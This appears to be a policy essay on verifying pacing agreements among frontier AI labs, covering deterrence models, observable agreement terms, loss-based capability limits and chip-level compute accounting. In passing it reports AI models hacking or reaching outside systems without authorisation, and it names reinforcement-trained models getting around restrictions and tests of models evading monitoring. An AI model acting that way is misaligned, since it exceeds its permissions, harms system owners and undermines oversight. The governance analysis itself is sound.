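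A discount factor of 0.8 a month can reflect the chance that the race ends, not only a lab's impatience. A lab that sees a 20 per cent chance each month that someone will win, after which no punishment matters, behaves as if d were 0.8 even if it is otherwise perfectly patient. It expects the race to last about five months. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress makes development more like a game that companies play only once. An inspection regime that deters cheating when progress is slow could therefore fail when progress is fast.

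The formula also shows that detection alone cannot deter a lab that likes the race at least as much as the agreement. For such a lab, c − p is zero or less, so it loses nothing by being caught, even if detection is certain. For other labs, a drafter can change the other terms as well as q. Penalties lower p, and limits on what a cheat could do with its secret progress lower t.

### A lead that punishment cannot undo

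So far we have assumed that the other labs can always take away a cheating lab's advantage once they find out. Suppose instead that six months of secret training would put a lab so far ahead that nothing its rivals did afterwards mattered, perhaps because its AI had begun to improve itself. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent each month, the probability that a cheating lab goes undetected for six months is 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent.

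Without the decisive lead, a 20 per cent detection rate would be ample, at nearly four times the patient lab's threshold. In discounted payoffs, that lab expects 60 from keeping the agreement and only about 37 from cheating until someone notices. When cheating can also win the lead, its value has two parts. The first six months of cheating, including the consequences if the others detect it in time, are worth about 30. The lead adds its value on the day the lab wins it, multiplied by 0.19 to allow for the odds of getting that far and for the wait. Cheating therefore becomes the better choice once the lead is worth more than about 158, or roughly 8 a month for ever. If the lead were worth 10 a month, the others would need a detection rate of about 23 per cent to deter cheating, compared with 5 per cent without the lead.

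Before the sixth month, the other labs can threaten to cut the cheat's payoff from 3 to 1 by going back to racing. Afterwards the cheat gets 8 whether they race or not, so punishment no longer works. Harsher penalties help only when the others catch the cheat in time. Even if they could cut a caught cheat's payoff to zero, cheating would still be worthwhile if the lead were worth a little over 11 a month.

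Detecting cheating quickly therefore matters more than being certain to detect it eventually. An audit that was sure to uncover cheating after seven months would deter nobody in this example. If the lead took only three months to win, a lab facing the same 20 per cent monthly risk of detection would win it undetected more than half the time. If the monthly risk were 50 per cent, fewer than 2 in 100 cheats would go undetected for six months. Before a drafter can say whether an inspection regime is good enough, the labs must estimate how long a secret programme would need to become decisive, and they may well disagree.

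### False alarms

Checks can also lead to false accusations. Suppose five labs have an agreement and each has a 2 per cent chance of being falsely accused in any month. The chance that none is falsely accused in a given month is 0.98^5, or about 90 per cent, so a false accusation occurs about once every ten months.

If any alarm ends the agreement for good, false alarms deprive honest labs of most of its benefit. With the payoffs used above and d = 0.95, an agreement without false alarms is worth 60 to each lab that keeps it, and a permanent race is worth 20. With false alarms, the agreement is worth only 34, so nearly two thirds of the gain over a race is lost even if nobody cheats. False alarms also make cheating more tempting, because a lab has less to lose by wrecking an agreement that will probably collapse soon anyway. Labs would now be deterred only if cheating raised the monthly chance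 of collapse by about 15 percentage points, compared with 5 without false alarms.

Labs could respond to an alarm by suspending the agreement for a fixed time and then resuming it. Suppose cheating adds 20 percentage points to the monthly chance of an alarm. Without false alarms, a six-month suspension is just enough to deter cheating. If an innocent lab is accused about every ten months, the suspension has to last 14 months, and the labs would spend more time racing than holding back. Reducing false alarms would help far more than lengthening suspensions. If each lab's monthly chance of being falsely accused fell from 2 per cent to half a per cent, a seven-month suspension would be enough, and the labs would need one only about once in forty months. Economists have developed theories about a similar trade-off in cartels.

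Rare cheating makes the problem worse. Suppose a lab cheats in one month out of a hundred, and the checks detect 20 per cent of cheating months but also lead to false accusations in 2 per cent of honest months. Only about 9 accusations in 100 would then be correct. The labs could require two independent checks to agree before they act. That would reduce false accusations to 0.04 per cent of honest months, but it would also reduce the chance of catching a real cheat to 4 per cent, just below the patient lab's threshold. A better rule would probably be to start a more thorough inspection after the first alarm and punish only what that inspection finds.

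### When knowing more about rivals adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of AI races, which suggests that even accurate information can do harm. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus their enmity to the losers, so losers with an enmity of 1 regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

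Each team chooses its safety once, as the best response to what the others choose. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
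| 2 teams, enmity 1, maximum 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, maximum 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, maximum 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, maximum 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take safety risks, and a team that knows it is barely ahead has to cut safety to stay there. When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1, so closer races are more dangerous. But when cutting corners matters a lot to winning and enmity is moderate, as in the third row, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With five hostile teams, what they know makes little difference because the risk is high regardless.

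The result does not show that verification is dangerous, because the teams in this model have no agreement and move only once, and the information is about their strength, not their conduct. Armstrong and colleagues themselves remark that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The model is still a reason to design checks that reveal little more than compliance. An inspector who confirms that a lab is below an agreed limit reveals much less than one who publishes by how much. States have had the same difficulty with weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* cites work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens a state's security.

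In recent models, firms can watch one another and respond, and this changes the answer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

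Whether an agreement to pace can last depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous a race would be. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), no monitoring can make the agreement hold, because the firms would rather race together than pace together. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can hold however slowly the firms learn of each other's progress, because racing is too dangerous to be worth it. In between, pacing can hold only if the firms learn of each other's internal progress quickly enough.

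The reason is that a firm racing in secret builds a milder version of the decisive lead. Its lead equals 1 − g times the detection lag, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If safety advances at half of top speed, a six-month lag produces a lead of three months' full-speed work. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it cannot close the gap, and the cheat earns higher profits until disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators. Their model thus reverses the lesson of *Racing to the Precipice* in the middle range of danger, where distrust can decide whether an agreement holds.

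*Racing to Ruin*, from two months earlier, reaches a more pessimistic result. In its model, a firm that stops cannot start again, its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay, and each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither firm would gain by changing only its own) ends in disaster. Faster news can make matters worse at first. A firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to keep racing until it gets that confirmation, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

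In one worked example, each firm sees about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is the rational type. Even this little trust can matter, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing for ever in the example. The unit of time is the average time a race would last before disaster. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than 2.3 units to arrive on average, an immediate joint stop is possible, though so is endless racing. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, the firms always race. A joint stop becomes possible again only if the delay is shorter still. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine the simultaneous halt that Anthropic asked for in June. In the model, every signal that a rival has stopped is true. If signals were unreliable, confirmation would be worth less, and it is hard to say whether the temptation to wait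 for it would shrink or the whole agreement would become more fragile.

These models have two firms, but there are at least five leading labs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also has only two players and lists that as a limitation, along with its assumption that both learn about safety at the same fixed rate. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, allow for more firms. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more competitors shifts spending from safety to speed and makes doom more likely if someone succeeds. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Such firms have much to gain from a binding agreement, but there are more of them to monitor, and each is another source of false alarms.

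*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three motives that the detection formula combines. A lab may race because it discounts the future, because part of the danger falls on others, or because it wants to take the prize from its rivals. The right remedy depends on the motive. Sharing the prize, for instance, would weaken the third motive but not the first.

Experiments offer a partial check on this theory. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules of a race game by Domingos and Han. Two companies compete, and from the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. A safe round moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe round by 1.5, but each unsafe round adds to the chance that the company loses everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates that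 two companies that always play safe expect a total of 59 each. Two that never do expect 68 each, before counting the chance of losing everything, so mutual safety is the better outcome only if that chance is above about 13 per cent. Below that, both companies do better if both are reckless, so there is no dilemma. In the game, a company that plays safe does not suffer from its rival's accident, whereas in a real catastrophe it would. Still, the paper's finding that falling behind drives unsafe development suggests that if inspectors published a league table of capabilities, they could push the labs at the bottom to take more risks.

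## Choosing terms that rivals can observe

The terms of an agreement strongly affect how likely labs are to catch a cheat, and how quickly. Rivals would know the same day if a lab released a model in February after promising to wait until March, but they might never find out if it broke a promise not to let AI systems run its research. Drafters can therefore make an agreement easier to check, even before arranging inspections, by preferring terms whose breach rivals would see.

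### Four questions to ask of each term

The drafter should start by imagining a specific breach, in which a lab under pressure takes a shortcut on a given date. Four questions then help to classify the term.

1. Can a rival see the breach from outside, using only what the public can see, read or buy?
2. How soon? The clock starts on the day of the breach, and the answer means little until the drafter compares it with the time a secret programme would need to win a decisive lead.
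3. How certainly? If two rivals could look at the same evidence and disagree, the term will produce false accusations as well as missed breaches.
4. Can a lab keep the letter of the term and defeat its purpose? An engineer who dislikes the agreement is a good person to ask.

A term that does well on all four criteria needs no inspectors. If rivals would miss a breach or discover it too late, the labs need inspectors or a substitute term whose breach rivals could observe. But if a lab could comply with a term's wording while defeating its purpose, the drafter has to rewrite the term first, because inspectors would only confirm that the lab had followed the wording.

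The table gives answers for nine possible terms, on the assumption that nobody is inspecting anything. They are rough judgements.

| Term | Can a rival see a breach? | How soon? | How certainly? | Keeping the letter, defeating the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | On the due date | Very, if the framework is missing; less so if it is merely poor | Publish a vague one, or weaken it later |
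| Delay a release | Yes | The same day | Very, if the term defines a new model | Release the model as an update to an old one, or use it internally |
| Report incidents | Only if a victim or an insider speaks | Days, months or never | Fairly, if the incident harmed an outsider | Define "incident" narrowly |
| Test before release | Partly, from a missing or thin test report | At release | Moderately | Test an earlier version, or test without much effort |
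| Cap compute | Rarely | Months | Poorly | Get more from each operation, or split one run into several |
| Limit capability | Only once the lab releases the model or publishes scores | Months | Poorly to moderately | Do badly on the chosen measure, or improve where it is blind |
| Limit internal use | No | Months or never | Poorly | Call the use "testing" |
| Limit AI-run research | No | Months or never | Very poorly | Have a person approve whatever the AI proposes |
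| Meet security standards | Only after a theft or break-in becomes public | Months or years | Poorly | Satisfy the checklist and leave other doors open |

Terms about documents and releases are the easiest for rivals to observe, but the terms that would restrain AI-run research concern a lab's internal work, which rivals can see very little of. A promised release date is still useful, because a lab that secretly trains a forbidden model earns nothing from customers until it sells the model, and the sale is public. The delay reduces the money a lab could make by cheating, but it doesn't prevent the lab from gaining a decisive lead by using the model internally.

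Inspectors can measure compute in several ways, but accurate measurement does not help if a compute cap applies to the wrong models. McCandlish remarked that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each, and 机器之心 notes that these included models that had advanced the frontier. A cap of 10^26 operations per training run would not have restricted those models. Caputo (2025) had already pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing rules on the assumption that larger pretraining was the way to better AI, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as having a model reason at length before it answers.

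If labs report only when an incident occurs, a withheld report looks the same as a month without incidents. An agreement can instead require a signed report every month, even from a lab with no incidents, so that anyone can see on the due date if one is missing. Rivals still can't tell that a report is false when it is filed, but if the incident surfaces later, the lab can hardly claim that it forgot to report it. This would help rivals tell cheating from accident, at least if the agreement defines "incident" precisely.

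Limits on AI-run research are probably the hardest to word. A lab might promise that people will direct its research and then have one researcher approve several hundred AI proposals a day. Even an inspector sitting next to that researcher might not be able to tell whether the lab was keeping its promise. Security standards are easier to write down, but public break-ins are weak evidence of whether a lab met them. A strong attacker can break into a careful lab, a careless lab can avoid a break-in by luck, and thieves who copy a model have good reason to keep the theft secret.

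### What outsiders noticed after Seoul

Earlier promises provide a rough test of these answers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US AI companies promised governments that they would each maintain and follow a safety framework, a document that sets risk thresholds and the safeguards a company must have once a model crosses them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly tracks changes to these frameworks and violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reviews the group's findings for 2025 and early 2026.

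xAI, Musk's AI company, missed a deadline. What it published in February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller framework followed in August, six months late. Anyone could see the gap on the due date, but that didn't hurry xAI much.

The August version barred xAI from deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The breach was plain to anyone who compared the two public numbers, but xAI said the threshold did not apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49 per cent. That may be a coincidence, but drafters should expect labs to aim just below any fixed threshold.

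The dispute over OpenAI's compliance concerned the wording of its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under the framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it conceded that the measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and that it had intended these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous. Rivals could read the evidence in OpenAI's own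 report, but nobody had the authority to decide whether it showed a breach.

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a benchmark of symbolic reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations whenever an update materially increases performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which suggested that Deep Think had been running on a new model. The benchmark score had made outsiders suspicious immediately, but they got good evidence only from Google's next release. If Google had delayed that release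 by six months, they would have had to wait that much longer for the evidence.

These cases were detected within days, but in every one the company had published a document or released a product. Gallagher describes no lab that secretly used a model internally against its own rules, though one would expect to find no such case whether labs never do this or do it constantly. Information about conduct inside a lab tends to come out late, when it comes out at all. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

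Anthropic's conduct shows that a lab can escape a commitment without breaking it. Before rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the company published a separate, much thinner document to satisfy SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The thinner document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy has no legal force. Gallagher remarks that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the thinner document would probably pass the company, because the document is so easy to comply with.

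Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said part of the reason for the rewrite was that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but a rival would have had no way to check. An agreement among labs should at least specify who may change its terms and how much notice they must give, so that a lab can't escape its commitments by rewriting them.

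Detecting a breach also does little good if the breach has no consequences. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 at almost $20 billion, or about $1 million every half hour.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the newest set of voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026. Its title does not refer to AI far beyond human ability. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly supplies the others with chips. They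 agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems. A rival cannot see the monitoring. It may see the monitoring fail, if a model breaks into somebody else's computers and the victim or the company makes that public.
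2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find. A rival sees nothing of this.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. A rival can learn that the auditor exists if either side announces it, but the auditor reports to the company's board.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports. A listed company such as Google's parent, Meta or Nvidia names its board committees in public filings, so a rival can check that the committee exists, though not whether its members ask hard questions.

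Rivals can therefore see part of the two outer layers, but only how they are organised. A company could hire a lenient auditor, give it a narrow brief and appoint an inattentive committee, and from outside it would look the same as a company that had done the job properly. The evidence rivals had about the inner controls in 2026 was mostly unfavourable, and much of it came from the companies themselves. By the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached other people's systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Companies with weaker monitoring may have had as many incidents and reported fewer.

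The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Rivals can observe this promise best, because everyone at a meeting would notice if a signatory were absent.

A company caught breaking any of these promises faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules, although the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei stressed to reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

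### Pachocki's common limit

On 22 November, soon after the agreement to work on standards, Pachocki published a specific proposal for common limits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman presented the proposal as a way to further the Accord's aims. A capability limit would be far more demanding than anything in the Accord, and Pachocki offered a number to measure it with.

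In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for pretraining loss on the grounds that developers' various methods mostly harness the intelligence a model has already gained from the much simpler process of pretraining. If so, pretraining loss, which measures prediction, should track underlying progress across different products and techniques. He published OpenAI's figures as a first step, while admitting that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

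According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The small-looking fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from about 2.7 equally likely choices to about 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

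A lower loss means a better model, so the limit would be a floor on loss. Labs would stay above it until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Labs would also agree on common tests and on ways to check one another's safety claims. Pachocki did not propose a level or start date for the first limit, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. He also did not name an outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

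A verifier matters under this proposal because rivals cannot measure the loss themselves. It is a property of the raw pretrained model, and customers get only the finished one. A lab could therefore release a model that broke the limit, and its rivals might be unable to prove the violation.

Labs also have little time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures, excluding its unreleased internal model. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. At this pace, a lab at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months. If labs disclosed a model's loss only when they released it, one of them could be well inside Pachocki's danger zone before the others knew it was close.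 The acceleration may be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, and OpenAI admits that it has little test data, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Kaplan replied for Anthropic, publishing the company's loss curve along with his objections. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for instance in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he disputed its use as a limit.

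OpenAI and Anthropic cannot directly compare their models' losses because each lab measures loss on its own code. OpenAI uses a fixed set from its codebase, which it keeps out of training. Some code is easier to predict than other code, so a loss of 0.8 at one company may represent a better or worse model than 0.8 at the other. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

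Models also divide text into fragments in different ways, which changes their average loss per fragment even on the same text. Suppose one lab's model divides a passage into 250 fragments with an average loss of 0.80, for a total loss of 200. A second lab's model predicts the passage equally well, so its total loss is also 200, but it divides the passage into 200 longer fragments, so its average loss is 1.00. If an agreement required an average loss of at least 0.90, the first lab would be in breach and the second would not.

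Dividing by characters fixes this, since both models then score 0.20 per character. A shared test text is also feasible. In a November 2026 post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 models from different developers, correcting for how they divide text and using only writing that appeared after their training data ended, so that none could have memorised it. Ivanov could download and run those models, but testing a frontier lab's unreleased model the same way would require access to it inside the lab. The labs could therefore agree on a measure fairly easily, but they would still have to trust one another to report their scores accurately.

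Labs would need less agreement about scales if each promised that its loss on its own fixed test would not fall by more than a certain percentage a year. The size of the fragments would then no longer affect the comparison, though differences between the texts still would. This would limit how fast loss falls instead of how low it can go, which is the design that Amodei has favoured and that suits whoever is ahead.

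A deeper problem is that labs can game the loss figure. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises Kaplan as arguing that a lab can move its loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. Ivanov notes in a footnote that, in an extreme case, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur.

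In a milder version, a lab takes a model with a loss of 0.76 and makes it put a tenth of its probability, at every step, on fragments that never appear in the test. The probability it gives to each correct fragment falls by a tenth, so its loss rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to roughly 0.865. Anyone who removes this wasted probability recovers the original model. At the pace of OpenAI's progress before 2026, this trick would hide almost five years of improvement, and at the pace since then about eight months. An evaluator with access to the model would probably catch it, but a rival who saw only the reported loss would not. There must also be subtler methods, such as keeping text that resembles the test out of pretraining and teaching it to the model later.

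OpenAI's published curve gives little idea of how common such tricks would become. The company has tracked the number privately since at least 2019, when it had good reason to want the figure to be accurate and low. But a limit would give every lab close to the floor a reason to look worse than it is.

Even if labs reported pretraining loss honestly, it would miss a lot of progress, as Kaplan's cases show. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, three successive Anthropic models, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. Loss can even rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, clearly lower than o3's 0.902, but scored 137 against o3's 149. A loss floor of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 while permitting the more capable o3.

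These scores come from Anthropic's own index, but other evidence supports them. Epoch AI, an independent research group, found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A floor just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI built in that time, with the exception of GPT-4.5.

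Ivanov roughly estimates how much a cap on perplexity could slow progress. Among the 19 models, all downloadable reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, while the frontier of such models rose by 13.3 points a year. Progress at fixed perplexity was therefore about 52 per cent of the full rate (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. That might be a worthwhile slowdown, or even the right one.

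However, the figure describes labs that were free to improve pretraining. Labs that could not do so would spend the money and chips elsewhere, most obviously on reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". One reason for concern is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, which sometimes includes getting around a restriction. A limit on pretraining could therefore make models harder to trust, even though it was meant to give people time to understand them.

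This objection is strongest against a limit based on loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose. He wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and he acknowledged that reasoning at length does not lower a model's perplexity. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who welcomed the publication, called perplexity a natural measure to track and to base limits on. The two companies disagree more about how far limits can rely on loss than about whether to use it.

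Kaplan would rather combine several measures: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also offered to share data with OpenAI and raised the idea of embedding evaluators in the labs. His measures are closer to the dangers people fear, but they are harder to apply reliably. The result of a test for evading monitoring depends on how hard the testers push the model, and a lab close to a limit has a reason not to push hard, much as Karnofsky described. Loss on a fixed text is a single calculation, so two competent evaluators with the same model should get the same answer.

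An agreement could use a model's loss as the trigger for outside testing. When the loss fell below an agreed level, the lab would have to admit evaluators, who would then run tests that are slower and easier to dispute than a loss measurement. The agreement would still need a way to discover the loss of models that a lab had kept secret.

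## Checking computing power and training runs

Chips are harder to hide than the models trained on them, so inspectors can start from the hardware. They find the chips, establish who controls them and what the chips are running, and test whether a declared training run is the one that took place. Researchers call the underlying bookkeeping compute accounting. If the declared work accounts for everything the chips could have done, no capacity is left for undeclared work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every agreement on pacing needs this bookkeeping, even one that never mentions compute, because a lab can use unmonitored chips to break nearly any rule.

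Suppose a lab uses 30,000 chips for a training run of 10^26 operations, and each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together the chips perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run takes about 96 days. If each chip draws 1.1 kilowatts, including its share of the overhead, the cluster needs 33 megawatts. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the run costs a little over $200 million.

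### Shavit's scheme of 2023

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, proposed the scheme that later designs build on. The scheme aims to show that nobody has used large numbers of specialised AI chips for a forbidden training run, without making the chips' owners reveal their data or models.

During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Under this scheme, the chip's firmware, its built-in software, pauses the work at random moments and copies those weights to the lab's own storage. The moments have to be random because a lab that knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights just before each copy. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data but that does not reveal the data, and stores it where the lab cannot rewrite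 it.

Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, at the data centre or at a neutral site. They check the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. The lab must account for every hash by producing a transcript of the training run it came from. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that a lab cannot leave any off the list.

The sample can be small because one incriminating chip is enough. If the lab in the example owns a million chips and used 30,000 of them in secret, a random sample of 76 has a 90 per cent chance of including one of the 30,000. If chips log one snapshot every ten days on average, the rate Shavit uses, about 5 per cent will log none in a month, so inspectors need a sample of 80 for the same chance of success. But if the 30,000 chips are missing from the list, inspectors could examine all the other 970,000 and find nothing.

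Shavit also estimates how many inspectors a worldwide regime would need, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching any training run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, the regime would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Inspection on this scale would be cheap by the standards of arms control, but the estimate leaves out the cost of building the logging into the chips.

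The design has two gaps that a lab could exploit. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation, so Shavit promises to catch only runs of at least twice the limit. Firmware also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until that problem is solved, some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and a lab planning a secret run would want to use those.

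### Finding the chips

Sales records are the obvious place to start, because only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips. A manufacturer knows how many chips it sold and who bought them first, but it may not know who has them now. Shavit warned in 2023 that governments might be unable to locate many of the hundreds of thousands already sold.

Outsiders already attempt a rough count of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents the newest of three public trackers, which cover their sale, ownership and use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. That range is too wide for anyone to notice 30,000 missing chips. Epoch AI also finds that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half of the world's supply. An inspector who watched every known site of all five would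 still miss most of the places where one of them could rent a hidden cluster.

Satellite images can reveal a new data centre by its size, cooling equipment and power lines, and its power supply limits how many chips it can run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed survey of verification methods, treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to other checks. An image does not show which chips are in the building or who is using them. The run in the example would need about 33 megawatts, and a cluster that size might stand out in an empty field but would be hard to notice on a large campus. Anthropic's deal for up to a million TPUs, Google's AI chips, was to bring more than a gigawatt online in 2026, according to The VC Corner's *Anthropic Just Hired a Nobel Laureate, an OpenAI Co-Founder*. The example run would need about 3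 per cent of that.

### Establishing who controls them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that some labs mainly rent their compute from other companies. These cloud providers can help verify a lab's computing power because they know how many chips it rents, where the chips are, how long it has them and what it pays. An agreement could require each lab to let its providers report these figures to an auditor, who would compare their total with the lab's own declaration.

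This works only for providers the auditor knows about. A lab could rent from an obscure provider or rent chips through another company. The lab's accounts might reveal the payment, but their total probably wouldn't look unusual. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The $200 million run would be about 2 per cent of that, and the budget grows by roughly 40 per cent a quarter. An auditor would do better to look for payments to unfamiliar suppliers.

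Bills also contain little information about how a customer uses the chips. A lab might rent 30,000 of them to serve its own customers and use them for training at night.

### Establishing what the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

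Chip-level logging could give the most complete record and leave the smallest margin of error, but everyone has to trust the chip. A manufacturer could build in a way to switch the logging off, and older chips that are easy to tamper with might need replacing.

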